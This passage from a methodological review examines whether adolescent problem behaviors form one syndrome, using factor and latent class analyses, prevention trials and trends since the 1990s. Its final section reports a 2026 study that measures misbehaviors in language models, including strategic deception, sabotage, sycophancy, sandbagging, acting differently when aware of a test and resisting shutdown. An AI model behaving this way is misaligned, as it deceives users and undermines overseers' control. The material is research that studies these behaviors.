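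| | Low/abstainers | Alcohol only | Polydrug use and crime | High crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 74.8% | 22.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Number of students | 2,858 | 849 | 82 | 32 |
| Alcohol (0–12) | 0.82 | 4.72 | 4.35 | 3.94 |
| Cannabis (0–12) | 0.03 | 0.50 | 8.48 | 1.59 |
| Other drugs (0–30) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 3.71 | 2.41 |
| Theft (0–9) | 0.07 | 0.41 | 1.16 | 4.38 |
| Violent crime (0–6) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 2.66 |
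| Vandalism and arson (0–6) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 3.31 |

The polydrug and high-crime classes, both small, scored far above the low class on every measure, which fits the idea of a syndrome. Even the "alcohol only" students had about six times the theft score of the low class, so their label is not strictly accurate. But a single scale of deviance cannot rank the two small classes, because the polydrug class used much more cannabis and the high-crime class stole much more. Drinking does not separate the serious cases from the rest, since the three upper classes drank about equally. Of the students outside the low class, 88 percent belonged to the alcohol class.

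The smallest class may be an artifact of the method. It has only 32 members, and most students' crime scores are at or near zero, with a long tail of higher scores. The standard version of the method for numerical scores assumes a bell curve within each class, so it can create an extra class just to cover such a tail. The choice of four classes is also uncertain. The published log likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better, is lower for five classes (−26,452.5) than for four (−26,052.6). Five classes should fit at least as well as four, because a five-class model can copy the four-class solution and leave one class empty. The program probably stopped before it found the best five-class solution, which might have fit better than the four classes that Björklund and colleagues chose.

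Studies in the United States disagree on whether the classes differ in the kind of deviance or only in the amount. Bartlett, Holditch-Davis and Belyea (2004), in *Clusters of Problem Behaviors in Adolescents*, used a related clustering method on 12,617 students in grades 7 to 12. They found a large "normal" cluster, a "problematic" one with more problems, and a small "deviant" one with the most, which stood out for drug selling and weapon use. The clusters were stable over time. *Grade-Level Differences in the Profiles of Substance Use and Behavioral Health Problems* reports low, moderate and high classes. Cutting a single scale into three would produce ordered groups like these.

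But *Latent class/profile analysis in research on school bullying behavior patterns* summarizes an analysis of cigarettes, alcohol, marijuana and bullying that produced different kinds of groups. These were uninvolved students, substance users, bullies, and students who both used substances and bullied. The last group made up 5.4 percent of the sample.

### Why classes and a factor can fit the same answers

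It is tempting to treat the discovery of classes as a refutation of a common factor. The mathematics does not allow this. If there are two classes, the covariance between two behaviors (their correlation before standardization) is:

covariance = s × (1 − s) × d₁ × d₂

Here s is the share of adolescents in one class, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two classes in the average level of each behavior. Each behavior has one such difference, and the differences multiply just as loadings do under one factor, so one factor perfectly fits the correlations that two classes produce. By the same reasoning, three factors can always reproduce the correlations from four classes.

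The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both can produce the numbers in the earlier table of drinking and theft. One assumes that 20 percent of adolescents belong to a prone class, in which 67 percent get drunk and 67 percent steal, while among the rest 8 percent get drunk and 8 percent steal. The other assumes that the tendencies to drink and to steal each follow a bell curve, with no separate classes, and correlate at about 0.57. The top fifth on each scale count as drinkers or thieves. Under either set of assumptions, 96 adolescents in 1,000 do both.

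If a third behavior follows the same pattern, the class model predicts that 61 in 1,000 will do all three, and the model with a single bell-shaped factor predicts 60. No ordinary survey could detect that difference. More detailed measures, such as how often each adolescent does each thing, are more likely to distinguish the two models, but the answer depends on assumptions about the shape of the scales.

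Sullivan, Childs and O'Connell (2010), in *Adolescent Risk Behavior Subgroups*, compared the approaches in a survey of 2,549 students at 38 high schools. Their four classes were abstainers, experimenters, and two groups that engaged in more risky behavior, in somewhat different patterns. The four-class model had a BIC of 42,873, compared with 43,687 for a three-factor model. A hybrid model, which combines classes with continuous differences, fit better than either, with the lowest BIC at 42,564. They describe this comparison as preliminary, and they had reduced several measures to yes or no. Still, the result fits quite well with the Swedish data, in which adolescents seem to differ in both the amount and the type of behavior.

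### Early sexual intercourse

Early intercourse is usually part of the cluster but not central to it. In Donovan and colleagues' 1985 sample, it had the lowest loading in both sexes, and the common factor explained about 32 percent of its variance among boys and 23 percent among girls. Measurement may partly explain these low loadings, since a single yes-or-no question about whether a student has ever had intercourse carries less information than a ten-item deviance scale.

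Unlike theft, intercourse becomes socially accepted with age, so its place in the syndrome changes as adolescents grow up. The New Zealand researchers described early sexual activity, alcohol abuse and cannabis use among girls as an accelerated transition to adulthood. This resembles the Jessors' idea of transition proneness and suggests that a girl who has intercourse at 15 may be eager to become an adult without being generally antisocial.

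Age can also inflate the association. Older students are more likely both to drink and to have had intercourse, so a survey that combines 13- and 18-year-olds will show a correlation even if the two behaviors are unrelated at every age. Estimates from one or two grades, like those from Colorado, are less prone to this inflation.

Sexual risk behavior differs from early sex. A 15-year-old who has had sex may use condoms, for example, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. *Syndemics of complex risk factors in adolescents* (2026) combines sexual risk behaviors with substance use, mental health and pandemic stress in a survey of 17,232 American students, and reports five profiles.

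Whether a study finds girls with multiple problems probably depends on the behaviors it covers. The New Zealand researchers asked about early sexual activity and found multiple problems about equally common in both sexes. In the Swedish sample, about 4.8 percent of boys and 1.5 percent of girls were in the two small classes, and 30 of the 32 students in the high-crime class were male. Björklund and colleagues used three measures of crime and none of sexual behavior, so their survey was better suited to finding the forms of deviance typical of boys. Real differences between the countries or periods could also have contributed.

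Studies have examined ethnic differences less precisely. In *Structure of health risk behavior among high school students*, Basen-Engquist, Edmundson and Parcel analyzed a statewide survey of 5,537 students with multidimensional scaling, which plots behaviors as points and places those that tend to go together near each other. They needed four dimensions, where a single syndrome would need only one, and they found differences by sex and by racial and ethnic group. *Grade-Level Differences* reports that members of its high-problem class were more likely to be White. This is a difference in how common problem behaviors are, and the correlations among the behaviors could still be the same in every group. Neither result shows whether early intercourse is a weaker part of the syndrome in some groups than in others.

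### School misconduct and school failure

School misconduct fits the syndrome better than early intercourse does, at least in early adolescence. In the Dutch survey by Reitz and colleagues, it correlated at about 0.6 with delinquency and aggression. Some of that correlation may come from overlapping definitions, because a schoolyard fight can count as school misconduct, aggression and delinquency at once.

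Failure at school is much less closely related to delinquency. Among boys in the three American cities, the correlation between persistent delinquency and persistent school problems was only about 0.04 in Pittsburgh, 0.16 in Denver and 0.2 in Rochester, calculated from the percentages that OJJDP reports. Poor grades were significantly related to delinquency only among the Denver boys, and dropping out only among those in Rochester, where it was far more common. Both also depend on the local schools, so they are impure measures of a student's willingness to break rules.

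Truancy falls somewhere between the two. It breaks a rule, but many otherwise conventional students do it occasionally. In Sweden, 21 percent of the students who later fell into the low class had been truant at 15 or 16, compared with 33 percent of the alcohol class, 62 percent of the polydrug class and 31 percent of the high-crime class. Truancy was more a sign of later drug use than of later crime, although the high-crime figure represents only about 10 students.

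These figures again illustrate the problem of overlap. Two years later, about 63 percent of the truants were in the low class, and only about 7 percent were in the two small, serious classes. About 2 percent of the students who had not been truant were in those two classes. Truants were therefore three to four times as likely to end up in a serious class, but a teacher who predicted this for every truant would have been wrong more than nine times out of ten.

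### Shared predictors and one behavior leading to another

The overlap that does exist could come from a shared disposition or from one behavior leading to another. Allen and colleagues looked for both processes in their 216 adolescents, aged 15 to 18, all in service programs for at-risk youth. They measured delinquency, unprotected intercourse, soft drug use and hard drug use twice.

They found evidence of each. Adolescents who initially expected social interactions to go badly were more likely to show several of the problem behaviors later. A shared cause would produce this pattern, though negative social expectations are not the same as unconventionality. Alcohol and marijuana use predicted increases in several other problem behaviors. Each behavior also had important characteristics of its own.

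The second finding is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. If drinking did not cause delinquency but was an early, visible sign of a disposition that later leads to theft, it would still predict an increase in theft. Controlling for the disposition would remove the association only if the researchers measured the disposition well, and no short assessment does that perfectly. Because the sample came from service programs, Berkson's bias may also have distorted the relations among the problems.

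Comparing identical twins is a stronger way to test questions such as whether early intercourse leads to delinquency. Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same home, so researchers can look at pairs in which one twin had intercourse earlier. If early intercourse promotes delinquency, the twin who started first should later be more delinquent, on average. If genes and upbringing explain the whole association, there should be no such difference. The comparison cannot rule out influences that differ between twins. For example, one twin may have had older friends who encouraged both sex and shoplifting.

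### How the syndrome's defenders can reply

Most of the person-level findings are compatible with what Jessor and his colleagues claimed, because a common cause need not produce all its effects in everyone. Few people with influenza, for example, have every symptom. Similarly, an unconventional girl whose friends smoke marijuana may start smoking it too but never steal.

Defenders can also object to the cut-offs. In the invented example, the correlation between the two underlying tendencies is 0.57, but it falls to 0.35 when each is reduced to a yes or no. The stricter the cut-off, the fewer adolescents exceed it on two behaviors at once. This objection has some force against the figures for persistent problems, but less against the Swedish classes, which Björklund and colleagues based on graded scores.

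The figures from the three cities are also good evidence for the defenders. Among boys with no persistent drug, school or mental health problem, 12 to 22 percent were persistent delinquents, compared with 26 to 47 percent of those with one such problem and 55 to 73 percent of those with two or more. If each further problem is another sign of the same underlying tendency, delinquency should rise steadily with the number of problems, as it does here, although an accumulation of separate misfortunes could also produce this pattern.

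Biglan, Brennan and colleagues (2004), in *Helping Adolescents at Risk*, emphasize the small group of adolescents who have many problems. They believe this group's existence has been clear since at least the Jessors' 1977 book, and that most prevention and treatment programs fail it by addressing only some of its problems. The 3 percent in Sweden and New Zealand would be such a group. OJJDP instead used its own figures to recommend identifying each young person's particular combination of problems and treating only those. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because programs for the few adolescents with many problems need not be given to everyone who drinks.

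Adult outcomes provide another argument for a general disposition. *The Association of Early Adolescent Problem Behavior With Adult Psychopathology* notes that it is unsurprising if early smokers later become addicted to nicotine, since smoking is a step toward addiction. But if early problem behavior reflects a general risk, early smoking should also predict adult disorders unrelated to tobacco. That result would be hard to explain by a taste for cigarettes alone. A chain of events could still explain it, for example if a boy's smoking got him suspended from school and the suspension led to the later disorders.

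## 1991 to 2026: whether the behaviors change together

If unconventionality causes drinking, theft and early intercourse, then anything that makes adolescents less unconventional should reduce all three. The one-factor model even predicts by how much. If only the factor changes, and everything specific to each behavior stays the same, then:

change in a behavior = its loading × change in the factor

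Both changes are in standard deviations. In the earlier invented example, the loadings were 0.8 for drinking, 0.7 for marijuana use, 0.6 for delinquency and 0.5 for early intercourse. A program that lowers the factor by half a standard deviation should therefore lower the four behaviors by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25.

Other explanations predict different patterns. If drinking and theft have separate causes that often affect the same adolescents, raising the price of beer will reduce drinking but not theft. If drinking itself leads to theft, the higher price will reduce both without making anyone more conventional. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by studying change, which a single survey does not allow, but only if they know what changed first. Much of the evidence since 1991 does not establish that order.

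### Risk factors and protective factors

In 1991 Jessor restated his theory in terms from epidemiology, where a *risk factor* is anything that makes a bad outcome more likely, such as high cholesterol for heart disease. He also widened its subject from problem behavior to *risk behavior*, meaning any behavior that can compromise an adolescent's health or development, whether or not society punishes it. He avoided the term "risk-taking" because it suggests that adolescents act for the thrill of danger, and few of them smoke because it might give them lung disease.

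The new framework adds two domains, biology and the social environment (including poverty and discrimination), to the three systems of 1977, which were personality, the perceived environment and behavior. Each domain contains risk factors and *protective factors*, such as a caring adult, a high value on achievement or regular church attendance. Protection is more than the absence of risk, since a boy can have delinquent friends and still be committed to school. It can reduce problem behavior directly, and it can also weaken the effect of risk, so that delinquent friends have less influence on a boy who likes school. Statisticians call this weakening *moderation*, and the weighted sums of 1977 could not represent it.

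Jessor thought that risk behaviors form an organized way of life. He concluded that programs should address the whole pattern, reduce risk while strengthening protection, and work in several domains. He criticized the "Just Say No" anti-drug campaign for ignoring the purposes that drug use serves for adolescents.

In 1995 Jessor and four colleagues tested whether protective factors moderate the relation between risk factors and problem behavior, using yearly questionnaires from a large school district in the Rocky Mountain region. In 1989, 2,410 students in grades 7 to 9 took part, and 1,591 answered all four surveys through 1992. The analysis covers the 1,486 of these who were white, Hispanic or Black. The researchers counted how many of six risk factors and seven protective factors each student had. A factor counted as present if the student's score was among the most extreme 30 percent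 or so. The outcome was an index of problem drinking, marijuana use, delinquency and sexual experience.

In the first year, demographic variables explained 10 percent of the variance in this index. The number of risk factors added 13 percentage points, the number of protective factors 1.3, and the interaction between the two 0.4. The interaction was statistically significant, and its size is easier to judge from the regression equation. According to the published coefficients, each additional risk factor raises the index by:

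7.96 − 0.85 × number of protective factors

The index has a standard deviation of about 30 points. Each risk factor adds 8 points for a student with no protective factors and only 2 for a student with all seven. But the average student had about two, which reduces the effect of each risk factor only to a little over 6 points.

The interaction appeared again in the second and third surveys but not in the fourth. In the first survey, it was not significant among boys, among Black students, or for sexual intercourse as a separate outcome. Jessor and his colleagues replied that such interactions are notoriously hard to detect outside experiments because few people have extreme scores on both risk and protection. A false interaction can also appear because adolescents at low risk often report almost no problem behavior. Protection cannot lower their scores much further, and this alone can make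 it seem to work only where risk is high.

In the same study, the researchers also examined change by using the 1989 answers to predict problem behavior one, two and three years later, after accounting for its level in 1989. Protection had a small but significant relation to later problem behavior each time (standardized coefficients of −0.07, −0.08 and −0.10). Risk had no significant relation (0.04, 0.03 and 0.04), and the interaction no longer predicted problem behavior. Jessor and his colleagues concluded that protection matters more than risk for change, but these figures are weak support for that conclusion, since neither count added as much as 1 percent to the explained variance.

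The outcome measure adds the problem behaviors into a total, which can fall because a student gives up drinking, theft and marijuana together or because he gives up drinking alone. The analysis therefore shows that protection predicts later problem behavior overall, but not that the separate behaviors change together.

### Students in Beijing and in an American city

In 2003 Jessor, two American colleagues and three researchers from Beijing Normal University tested the model in two very different societies. They gave a 36-page questionnaire to students in grades 7 to 9 at seven schools in Beijing and nine in a city in the Rocky Mountain region. The outcome was an index of delinquency, smoking and problem drinking. It left out marijuana, which almost no one in Beijing reported using, and sexual intercourse, which the Beijing questionnaire did not cover.

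| | Beijing | American city |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,739 | 1,596 |
| Share of those invited who took part | 98% | 74% |
| Students living with both biological parents | 83% | 45% |
| Average correlation among the three behaviors | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Variance in the index explained by the full model | 44% | 46% |
| Added by protective factors | 17 points | 25 points |
| Added by risk factors after protection | 6 points | 8 points |
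| Added by interactions of protection and risk | 9 points | 7 points |

Demographic variables account for most of the remaining explained variance. The ranking of protection above risk depends on the order in which the researchers entered the two. When they reversed the order, protection added only 7 points in Beijing and 8 in the American city, about as much as risk had added in the original order.

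In both cities the strongest protection came from what the researchers called controls, such as an adolescent's own disapproval of misconduct, parents who would punish it, and strict school rules. Controls were also the only kind of protection that weakened the effect of risk. The interactions were much larger than in 1995, but most students scored near the bottom of the index, so a floor effect could have contributed to them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a tobit model, a form of regression that allows for many scores at a minimum. Four of the six interactions remained significant, which makes it unlikely that moderation is only an artifact of the scale.

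The behaviors had similar predictors in Beijing and the American city. The model explained 36 percent of the variance in delinquency, 23 percent in smoking and 26 percent in problem drinking in Beijing, compared with 41, 27 and 27 percent in the American city. This is good evidence that the association between controls and problem behavior is not limited to Americans, but weaker evidence for a causal model, because students reported both the predictors and the outcomes. When the team asked several hundred parents about many of the same circumstances, most correlations between their answers and their children's were only 0.15 to 0.34.

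The differences in average levels only partly fit the theory. Beijing students reported less problem behavior and stronger controls, as the theory predicts. But they also had lower self-esteem, lower expectations of success, and easier access to cigarettes and alcohol at home, all of which should have increased problem behavior according to the theory. The two cities differ in so many ways that this comparison cannot show which differences matter.

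### What prevention trials changed

Randomized trials come closer to testing a shared cause. Because people are assigned to a program at random, later differences between the groups are probably effects of the program. MacArthur, Caldwell and colleagues (2018), in *Individual-, family-, and school-level interventions targeting multiple risk behaviours in young people*, reviewed 70 trials of programs that aimed to prevent at least two risk behaviors and addressed four on average. The programs targeted alcohol in 55 trials, drug use and antisocial behavior in 53 each, and tobacco in 42. Fifty-five of the 70 trials took place in the United States.

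The clearest results are for universal school programs, which all students receive regardless of risk. The table shows effects up to 12 months after the program. An odds ratio below 1 means the behavior was less common among students who received the program. If 20 percent of students outside the program drink, an odds ratio of 0.72 implies that about 15 percent of students in it do.

| Behavior | Trials | Participants | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Quality of evidence |
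|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use | 8 | 8,751 | 0.72 (0.56–0.92) | Moderate |
| Illicit drug use | 5 | 11,058 | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | Low |
| Tobacco use | 9 | 15,354 | 0.77 (0.60–0.97) | Moderate |
| Cannabis use | 5 | 4,140 | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) | Moderate |
| Antisocial behavior | 13 | 20,756 | 0.81 (0.66–0.98) | Very low |
| Unhealthy diet | 3 | 6,441 | 0.82 (0.64–1.06) | Moderate |
| Sexual risk behavior | 6 | 12,633 | 0.83 (0.61–1.12) | Low |
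| Physical activity (higher is better) | 4 | 6,441 | 1.32 (1.16–1.50) | Moderate |

MacArthur and colleagues concluded that these programs may prevent tobacco, alcohol and illicit drug use and antisocial behavior, and may increase physical activity, but do not prevent the other behaviors. For cannabis, diet and sexual risk behavior, the intervals include 1, so the programs may have had no effect. The estimates for all seven unwanted behaviors, however, lie between 0.72 and 0.83, and the intervals are wide enough that chance could easily produce the difference between the two extremes, alcohol and sexual risk behavior. The trials therefore do not show that drinking falls while sexual behavior stays the same, since a modest reduction in all seven would fit the figures about as well.

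The similar estimates are not strong evidence for a general reduction either, because they come from different sets of trials. Some programs that reduced drinking were not tested for effects on antisocial behavior. For several outcomes, results also varied between trials by more than chance would explain. A program that reduces several behaviors in the same students is stronger evidence, and MacArthur and colleagues report some evidence of benefits for three or more behaviors at once.

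Programs aimed at individual adolescents at higher risk did worse. In four trials with 764 participants, the odds ratio for antisocial behavior was 1.21 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.60), and for alcohol it was 1.02. These results offer little support for Biglan and colleagues' argument that the few adolescents with many problems need programs that address all of them. But no outcome had more than four such trials, too few to rule out a useful effect. Seven of the 70 trials in the review reported an increase in some risk behavior.

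A later meta-analysis by an overlapping team, *Individual-, family- and school-based interventions to prevent multiple risk behaviours* (Tinner, Palmer and colleagues, 2022), concentrates on alcohol, tobacco and drugs. It therefore has less bearing on whether delinquency and sexual behavior change along with substance use.

### Why a program with several parts cannot identify a common cause

Suppose a school teaches students how to refuse a drink, discusses how theft harms its victims, and advises parents on supervision. A year later, drinking and theft have both fallen by 0.2 standard deviations. The program may have made the students more conventional, which reduced both behaviors. Or the lesson on refusal may have reduced drinking while the discussion of victims reduced theft. Both explanations predict the same results, so a larger trial with the same design could not distinguish them.

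The result for physical activity suggests that programs may affect each behavior separately. Exercise is not obviously the opposite of problem behavior, and many conventional teenagers dislike it. Yet physical activity increased, with consistent results across the four trials. A program that includes exercise can get students to exercise more without changing a general disposition, and its lessons on alcohol may work just as specifically. Jessor's idea of a way of life that includes health habits could also explain the result, but he found only modest correlations between problem behavior and health-promoting behavior.

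A program aimed at one behavior would provide a better test if researchers also measured behaviors it does not cover. If a campaign against underage drinking also reduces theft, the two are connected, but the connection could be a shared disposition or an effect of drinking on theft. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing a program that targets only a supposed common cause, such as weak commitment to school, and does not discuss drinking or theft. If one common factor explains the behaviors, they should all fall in proportion to their loadings on it. MacArthur and colleagues included only trials that aimed to change at least two behaviors, so their review leaves out trials that targeted one behavior and measured the effects on others.

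Another solution is a factorial trial, which randomly assigns some schools to an alcohol program, some to a theft program, some to both and some to neither. If each program reduces only its own target, the behaviors do not share the causes that these programs change. If each program reduces both behaviors, they probably share those causes, or one behavior affects the other. Such a trial needs many schools, because effects this small are hard to detect even when only two groups are compared. It would also show whether combining the programs has a larger effect than adding their separate effects would predict. According to *Integrated Theory-Based Health and Development Interventions for Young People*, one review of school programs found only limited evidence of such an added benefit.

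Jessor's advice to make programs comprehensive may well be right for helping adolescents, since a school that doesn't know which component works has reason to use several. But comprehensive programs are among the least useful for testing his theory. *Community mobilisation approaches to preventing adolescent multiple risk behaviour* notes that they have usually addressed proximal causes such as peers and family instead of the wider social environment, which is also part of his framework. The trials therefore provide little evidence on whether reducing poverty, for example, would reduce several behaviors together.

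### The fall in risk behavior since the 1990s

Since the late 1990s, smoking, drinking and several other risk behaviors have become much less common among adolescents in many rich countries, a much larger change than any prevention program has produced. In *A latent class analysis of change and continuity in adolescent health*, Stevely, Gray and colleagues (2023) analyzed four surveys covering a total of 5,942 English 15-year-olds. The percentages in the table are theirs. The last column is a new calculation of how far the curve of underlying tendencies must have moved to produce each change. It assumes, as in the earlier example of drinking and theft, that the curve is bell-shaped and the cut-off is fixed.

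| Behavior | 2001/02 | 2013/14 | Fall in the underlying tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks every week | 46% | 8% | 1.3 standard deviations |
| Smokes | 32% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Has ever used cannabis | 40% | 19% | 0.6 |
| Has ever had intercourse | 38% | 20% | 0.5 |

Smoking, cannabis use and intercourse fell by similar amounts. A single factor with a loading of about 0.75 on each could account for their decline if its average fell by about 0.8 standard deviations. Drinking fell about twice as far, so its loading on the same factor would have to be about 1.5, but a standardized loading cannot exceed 1. Something specific to alcohol must therefore also have changed, unless the other three behaviors are much less closely related than most studies suggest.

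Stevely and colleagues sorted the 15-year-olds into three latent classes. The "overall unhealthy" class, likely to drink, smoke and use cannabis, shrank from 39 to 18 percent, while the "overall healthy" class grew from 21 to 41 percent. The third class, mostly abstainers with other risks, hardly changed in size. This apparent general shift away from problem behavior does not seem to explain all of the fall in drinking, because weekly drinking also fell from 71 to 28 percent within the unhealthy class. If only the class sizes had changed, at least 31 percent of 15-year-olds would still have been drinking every week in 2013/14, not 8 percent. The comparison is approximate because Stevely and colleagues let the profile of each class vary between surveys, so the unhealthy class of 2013 was a different kind of group from that of 2001.

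*A Decline in Propensity Toward Risk Behaviors Among U.S. Adolescents* (2019) is the most direct application of factor analysis to the decline. It uses national surveys from 1999 to 2017, which asked 147,800 high school students about substance use, delinquency and sexual activity. A single factor explained 53 to 62 percent of the variance, with the lowest share among girls in the two upper grades and the highest among boys in the two lower grades. Average scores on this factor fell by 0.54 to 0.73 standard deviations, depending on sex and grade.

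Such a shift could cause a large drop in any one behavior. If 30 percent of students engage in a behavior with a loading of 0.75, a fall of 0.65 in the factor reduces that share to about 16 percent. The actual declines varied considerably. Every behavior except carrying weapons became less common by an average of 1 to 6 percent a year relative to its earlier level. Over 18 years, 1 percent a year adds up to a fall of about a sixth, and 6 percent to about two-thirds.

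Researchers can compare a factor's average across years only if the behaviors are related to it in the same way each year. Otherwise they may mistake a change in one behavior's meaning for a change in the general tendency. The American analysis used a method called alignment, which allows for some such differences. It found a mostly stable structure, with notable exceptions involving cigarettes and cannabis, whose prevalence changed differently from that of the other behaviors. Also, if a survey covers cigarettes but not vaping, students who switch to vaping will make risk behavior appear to decline.

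The stable structure supports the idea of a general decline, because separate trends would not necessarily follow the factor's loadings. It does not show that the declines had a shared cause, because a factor's estimated average will fall whenever its behaviors fall roughly in proportion to their loadings. This would happen even if smoking fell because of taxes, drinking because of stricter parents and fighting because of better schools.

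The syndrome may not explain the decline, because the causes of differences among people at one time need not be the causes of change in the whole population. The tallest children in a school class usually have tall parents, but better nutrition can make the next generation taller without any change in its genes. Similarly, unconventionality might explain why one student drinks and another doesn't, while something else explains why both drink less than students did in 1999.

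### One trend, separate trends or a cascade

In *Sex, drugs, smokes and booze*, Ball (2019) found strong declines in smoking, drinking, cannabis use and sexual activity among adolescents under 16 in New Zealand, Australia, England and the United States. According to Ball, the declines may be a single trend with shared causes, separate trends that happened to coincide, or a *cascade*, in which a fall in one behavior leads to a fall in others.

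Trends were similar across countries with different laws on alcohol, tobacco and drugs, which suggests that broad social change was responsible. But smoking began to fall several years before drinking in many countries, which is harder to reconcile with a single cause. A shared cause could still act at different speeds, for instance if students give up a habit more readily once their friends have dropped it, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

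Although problem behavior fell, Ball found no matching improvement in diet, exercise, condom use or mental health, and many of these indicators got worse. This is evidence against a general turn toward healthy living, and so against the broadest version of Jessor's life-style concept. His list of risk factors includes depression and hopelessness, so if mental health deteriorated, problem behavior should have risen, other things being equal. Its fall is a difficulty for the list, but not a serious one, because hopelessness correlated at only 0.11 with problem behavior in the 1995 study.

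Sexual behavior has followed the trend less consistently than substance use. In Australia, substance use and youth offending have fallen since 2000, but national figures show more early intercourse and less condom use over much of the period, even as teenage pregnancies declined. Ball found less sexual activity among Australians under 16, so the result may depend on the survey and the ages it covers. If early intercourse did increase, a general decline in unconventionality can't have been the only influence on it. Early intercourse has low loadings in several factor analyses, so other influences could move it against the trend more easily than they could the other behaviors.

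Ball also tested possible causes in repeated national surveys of New Zealand students by checking whether the differences between survey years shrank after accounting for each cause. For example, if cannabis use fell because parents supervised their children more closely, it should have differed little between years among students whose parents supervised them equally closely. Parental monitoring, family connectedness and school connectedness made no significant contribution to the differences between years. These factors resemble the distal variables in Jessor's theory, such as parental control and a positive attitude toward school.

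Students' falling approval of smoking and drinking accounted for much of the decline in both. This supports separate causes if the attitudes changed first. But students may disapprove of smoking because they and their friends don't smoke, and repeated surveys of different students cannot show whether the attitudes or the behavior changed first.

Ball found that the falls in smoking and binge drinking explained most of the decline in cannabis use and sexual activity, while shared causes at home, at school and in leisure time explained little more. It seems that declines in some behaviors led to declines in others. For example, a student who no longer drinks at parties may have fewer chances to try cannabis or have sex.

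However, a single trend would produce much the same result. Suppose that no behavior affects any other and that one factor causes the whole decline. If researchers account for some of the behaviors and then look at the fall in another, the share of that fall they will appear to explain is:

share explained = S ÷ (1 + S)

Here S is the sum of loading² ÷ (1 − loading²) over the behaviors they adjust for. If binge drinking has a loading of 0.8 and smoking 0.7, S is 2.74 and the share is 73 percent. Smoking and drinking would then seem to explain almost three-quarters of the fall in cannabis use even though they had no effect on it, because they are good indicators of the factor that caused it. Adjusting for every measured shared cause first would help only if the surveys measured the right causes well. More recent international evidence is still mixed on whether there was a cascade, and it supports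 shared causes more than Ball's New Zealand tests did.

Lewycka, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Downwards trends in adolescent risk-taking behaviours in New Zealand*, gave more weight to policies aimed at particular behaviors. Smoking, binge drinking, drug use, risky driving and violence all fell among New Zealand students between 2001 and 2012. During those years the country banned smoking in bars and indoor workplaces, raised taxes on light spirits, raised the minimum driving age from 15 to 16 and set a zero blood-alcohol limit for drivers under 20. The researchers thought such measures very likely contributed. They doubted that the 2008 financial crisis was a main cause, since many of the largest declines came before it.

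These are expert judgments based on timing and earlier research, not estimates of each policy's effect. Some of the timing does not fit. The higher driving age and the ban on alcohol for young drivers took effect only in 2011, so they can explain little of the earlier change in driving. New Zealand had made alcohol easier to obtain in the years before the decline, partly by lowering the purchase age to 18. Policy is a more plausible explanation for the change in smoking, because restrictions on sales, advertising and public use had accumulated since the 1990s.

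Lewycka and colleagues also mention research on American adolescents in which substance use fell but the preference for taking risks did not. If a general disposition caused the decline, that disposition should have changed at least somewhat. Risk preference is not the same as unconventionality, but the result shows that behavior can change without a matching change in a trait that predicts it. A direct test would check whether tolerance of deviance and other measures of unconventionality fell over the same years by the two-thirds of a standard deviation that the American factor analysis implies.

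The shared cause with the most support is that adolescents now spend less unsupervised time with friends, and in particular go out less in the evening. Ball judged this to be a common cause of several declines internationally, and the New Zealand figures from 2007 to 2012 are consistent with it. It could reduce drinking, smoking, cannabis use and sex together by removing some of the shared occasions for them that Donovan and Jessor mentioned in 1985. If that is what changed, a teenager who now stays at home with a phone may be no more conventional than one who went out to a party in 1999.

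## 2025 to 2026: whether misbehaviors in language models form one factor

Researchers cannot make randomly chosen teenagers start stealing to see whether they also begin to drink, but they can run a similar experiment on language models. A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models further to act as assistants, which sometimes give deceptive answers, flatter users or help with harmful requests. A researcher can train one of these faults into a copy of a model and compare it with a copy without this training.

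This makes it possible to separate two questions. The first is whether models that misbehave in one way also misbehave in others, which is what Donovan and Jessor asked about adolescents. The second is whether training one misbehavior into a model also produces others. If it does, the model has *entangled dispositions*, tendencies that change together. The two answers can differ because a company that trains its models carefully against deception probably also trains them against leaking private data. The two faults may therefore correlate across models even if changing one in a given model would not change the other.

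### 37 behaviors in 24 models

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, studied whether misbehaviors correlate. They assembled 904 test conversations, many of which put a model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses $90 on every customer, and answers objections by mentioning the $2 million he raised for an earlier company. Each conversation tests one of 37 behaviors, with about 24 conversations per behavior. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, scored the results from 1 (shows exactly the fault being tested) to 5 (exemplary).

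Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine companies. The models take the place of the adolescents in the earlier studies, and high scores mean good behavior. Of the 666 correlations between behaviors, 95.3 percent were positive, and the mean was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2 percent of the variance and the second only 7.8 percent. Petrova and Burden concluded that alignment, meaning roughly that a model acts as its developers and users intend, is a unified construct comparable to general intelligence. The loadings on the first component vary widely, however, as this selection shows:

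| Behavior | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Avoiding long-term sabotage | 0.928 | 86% |
| Not agreeing merely to please the user | 0.885 | 78% |
| Refusing to produce harmful content | 0.663 | 44% |
| Accepting valid corrections | 0.468 | 22% |
| Behaving properly when aware of a test | 0.365 | 13% |
| Not underperforming on purpose | 0.232 | 5% |
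| Responding properly to shutdown (self-preservation) | −0.113 | 1% |

Some loadings are low because the scores barely vary. Every model scored between 4.40 and 5.00 on behavior when aware of a test, which leaves little variation to correlate with other behaviors. Overlapping definitions may explain some of the high loadings. The list includes deception, strategic deception, deception resistance and honesty as separate behaviors, and the first two correlate at 0.932.

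The mean correlation of 0.54 is much higher than the averages of 0.15 to 0.24 for adolescents in 125 countries. But the adolescent correlations are between single survey questions, whereas each model's score is an average over about 24 conversations. Averaging reduces random error, which raises correlations.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also found one dominant factor when it applied factor analysis to models' refusals of harmful requests in multiple languages. The first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, and the paper infers that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. But refusal is only one kind of behavior, so the result is like finding a single factor among questions about different drugs, and it does not show that a model that refuses reliably is also honest.

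### How much the agreement among the statistics shows

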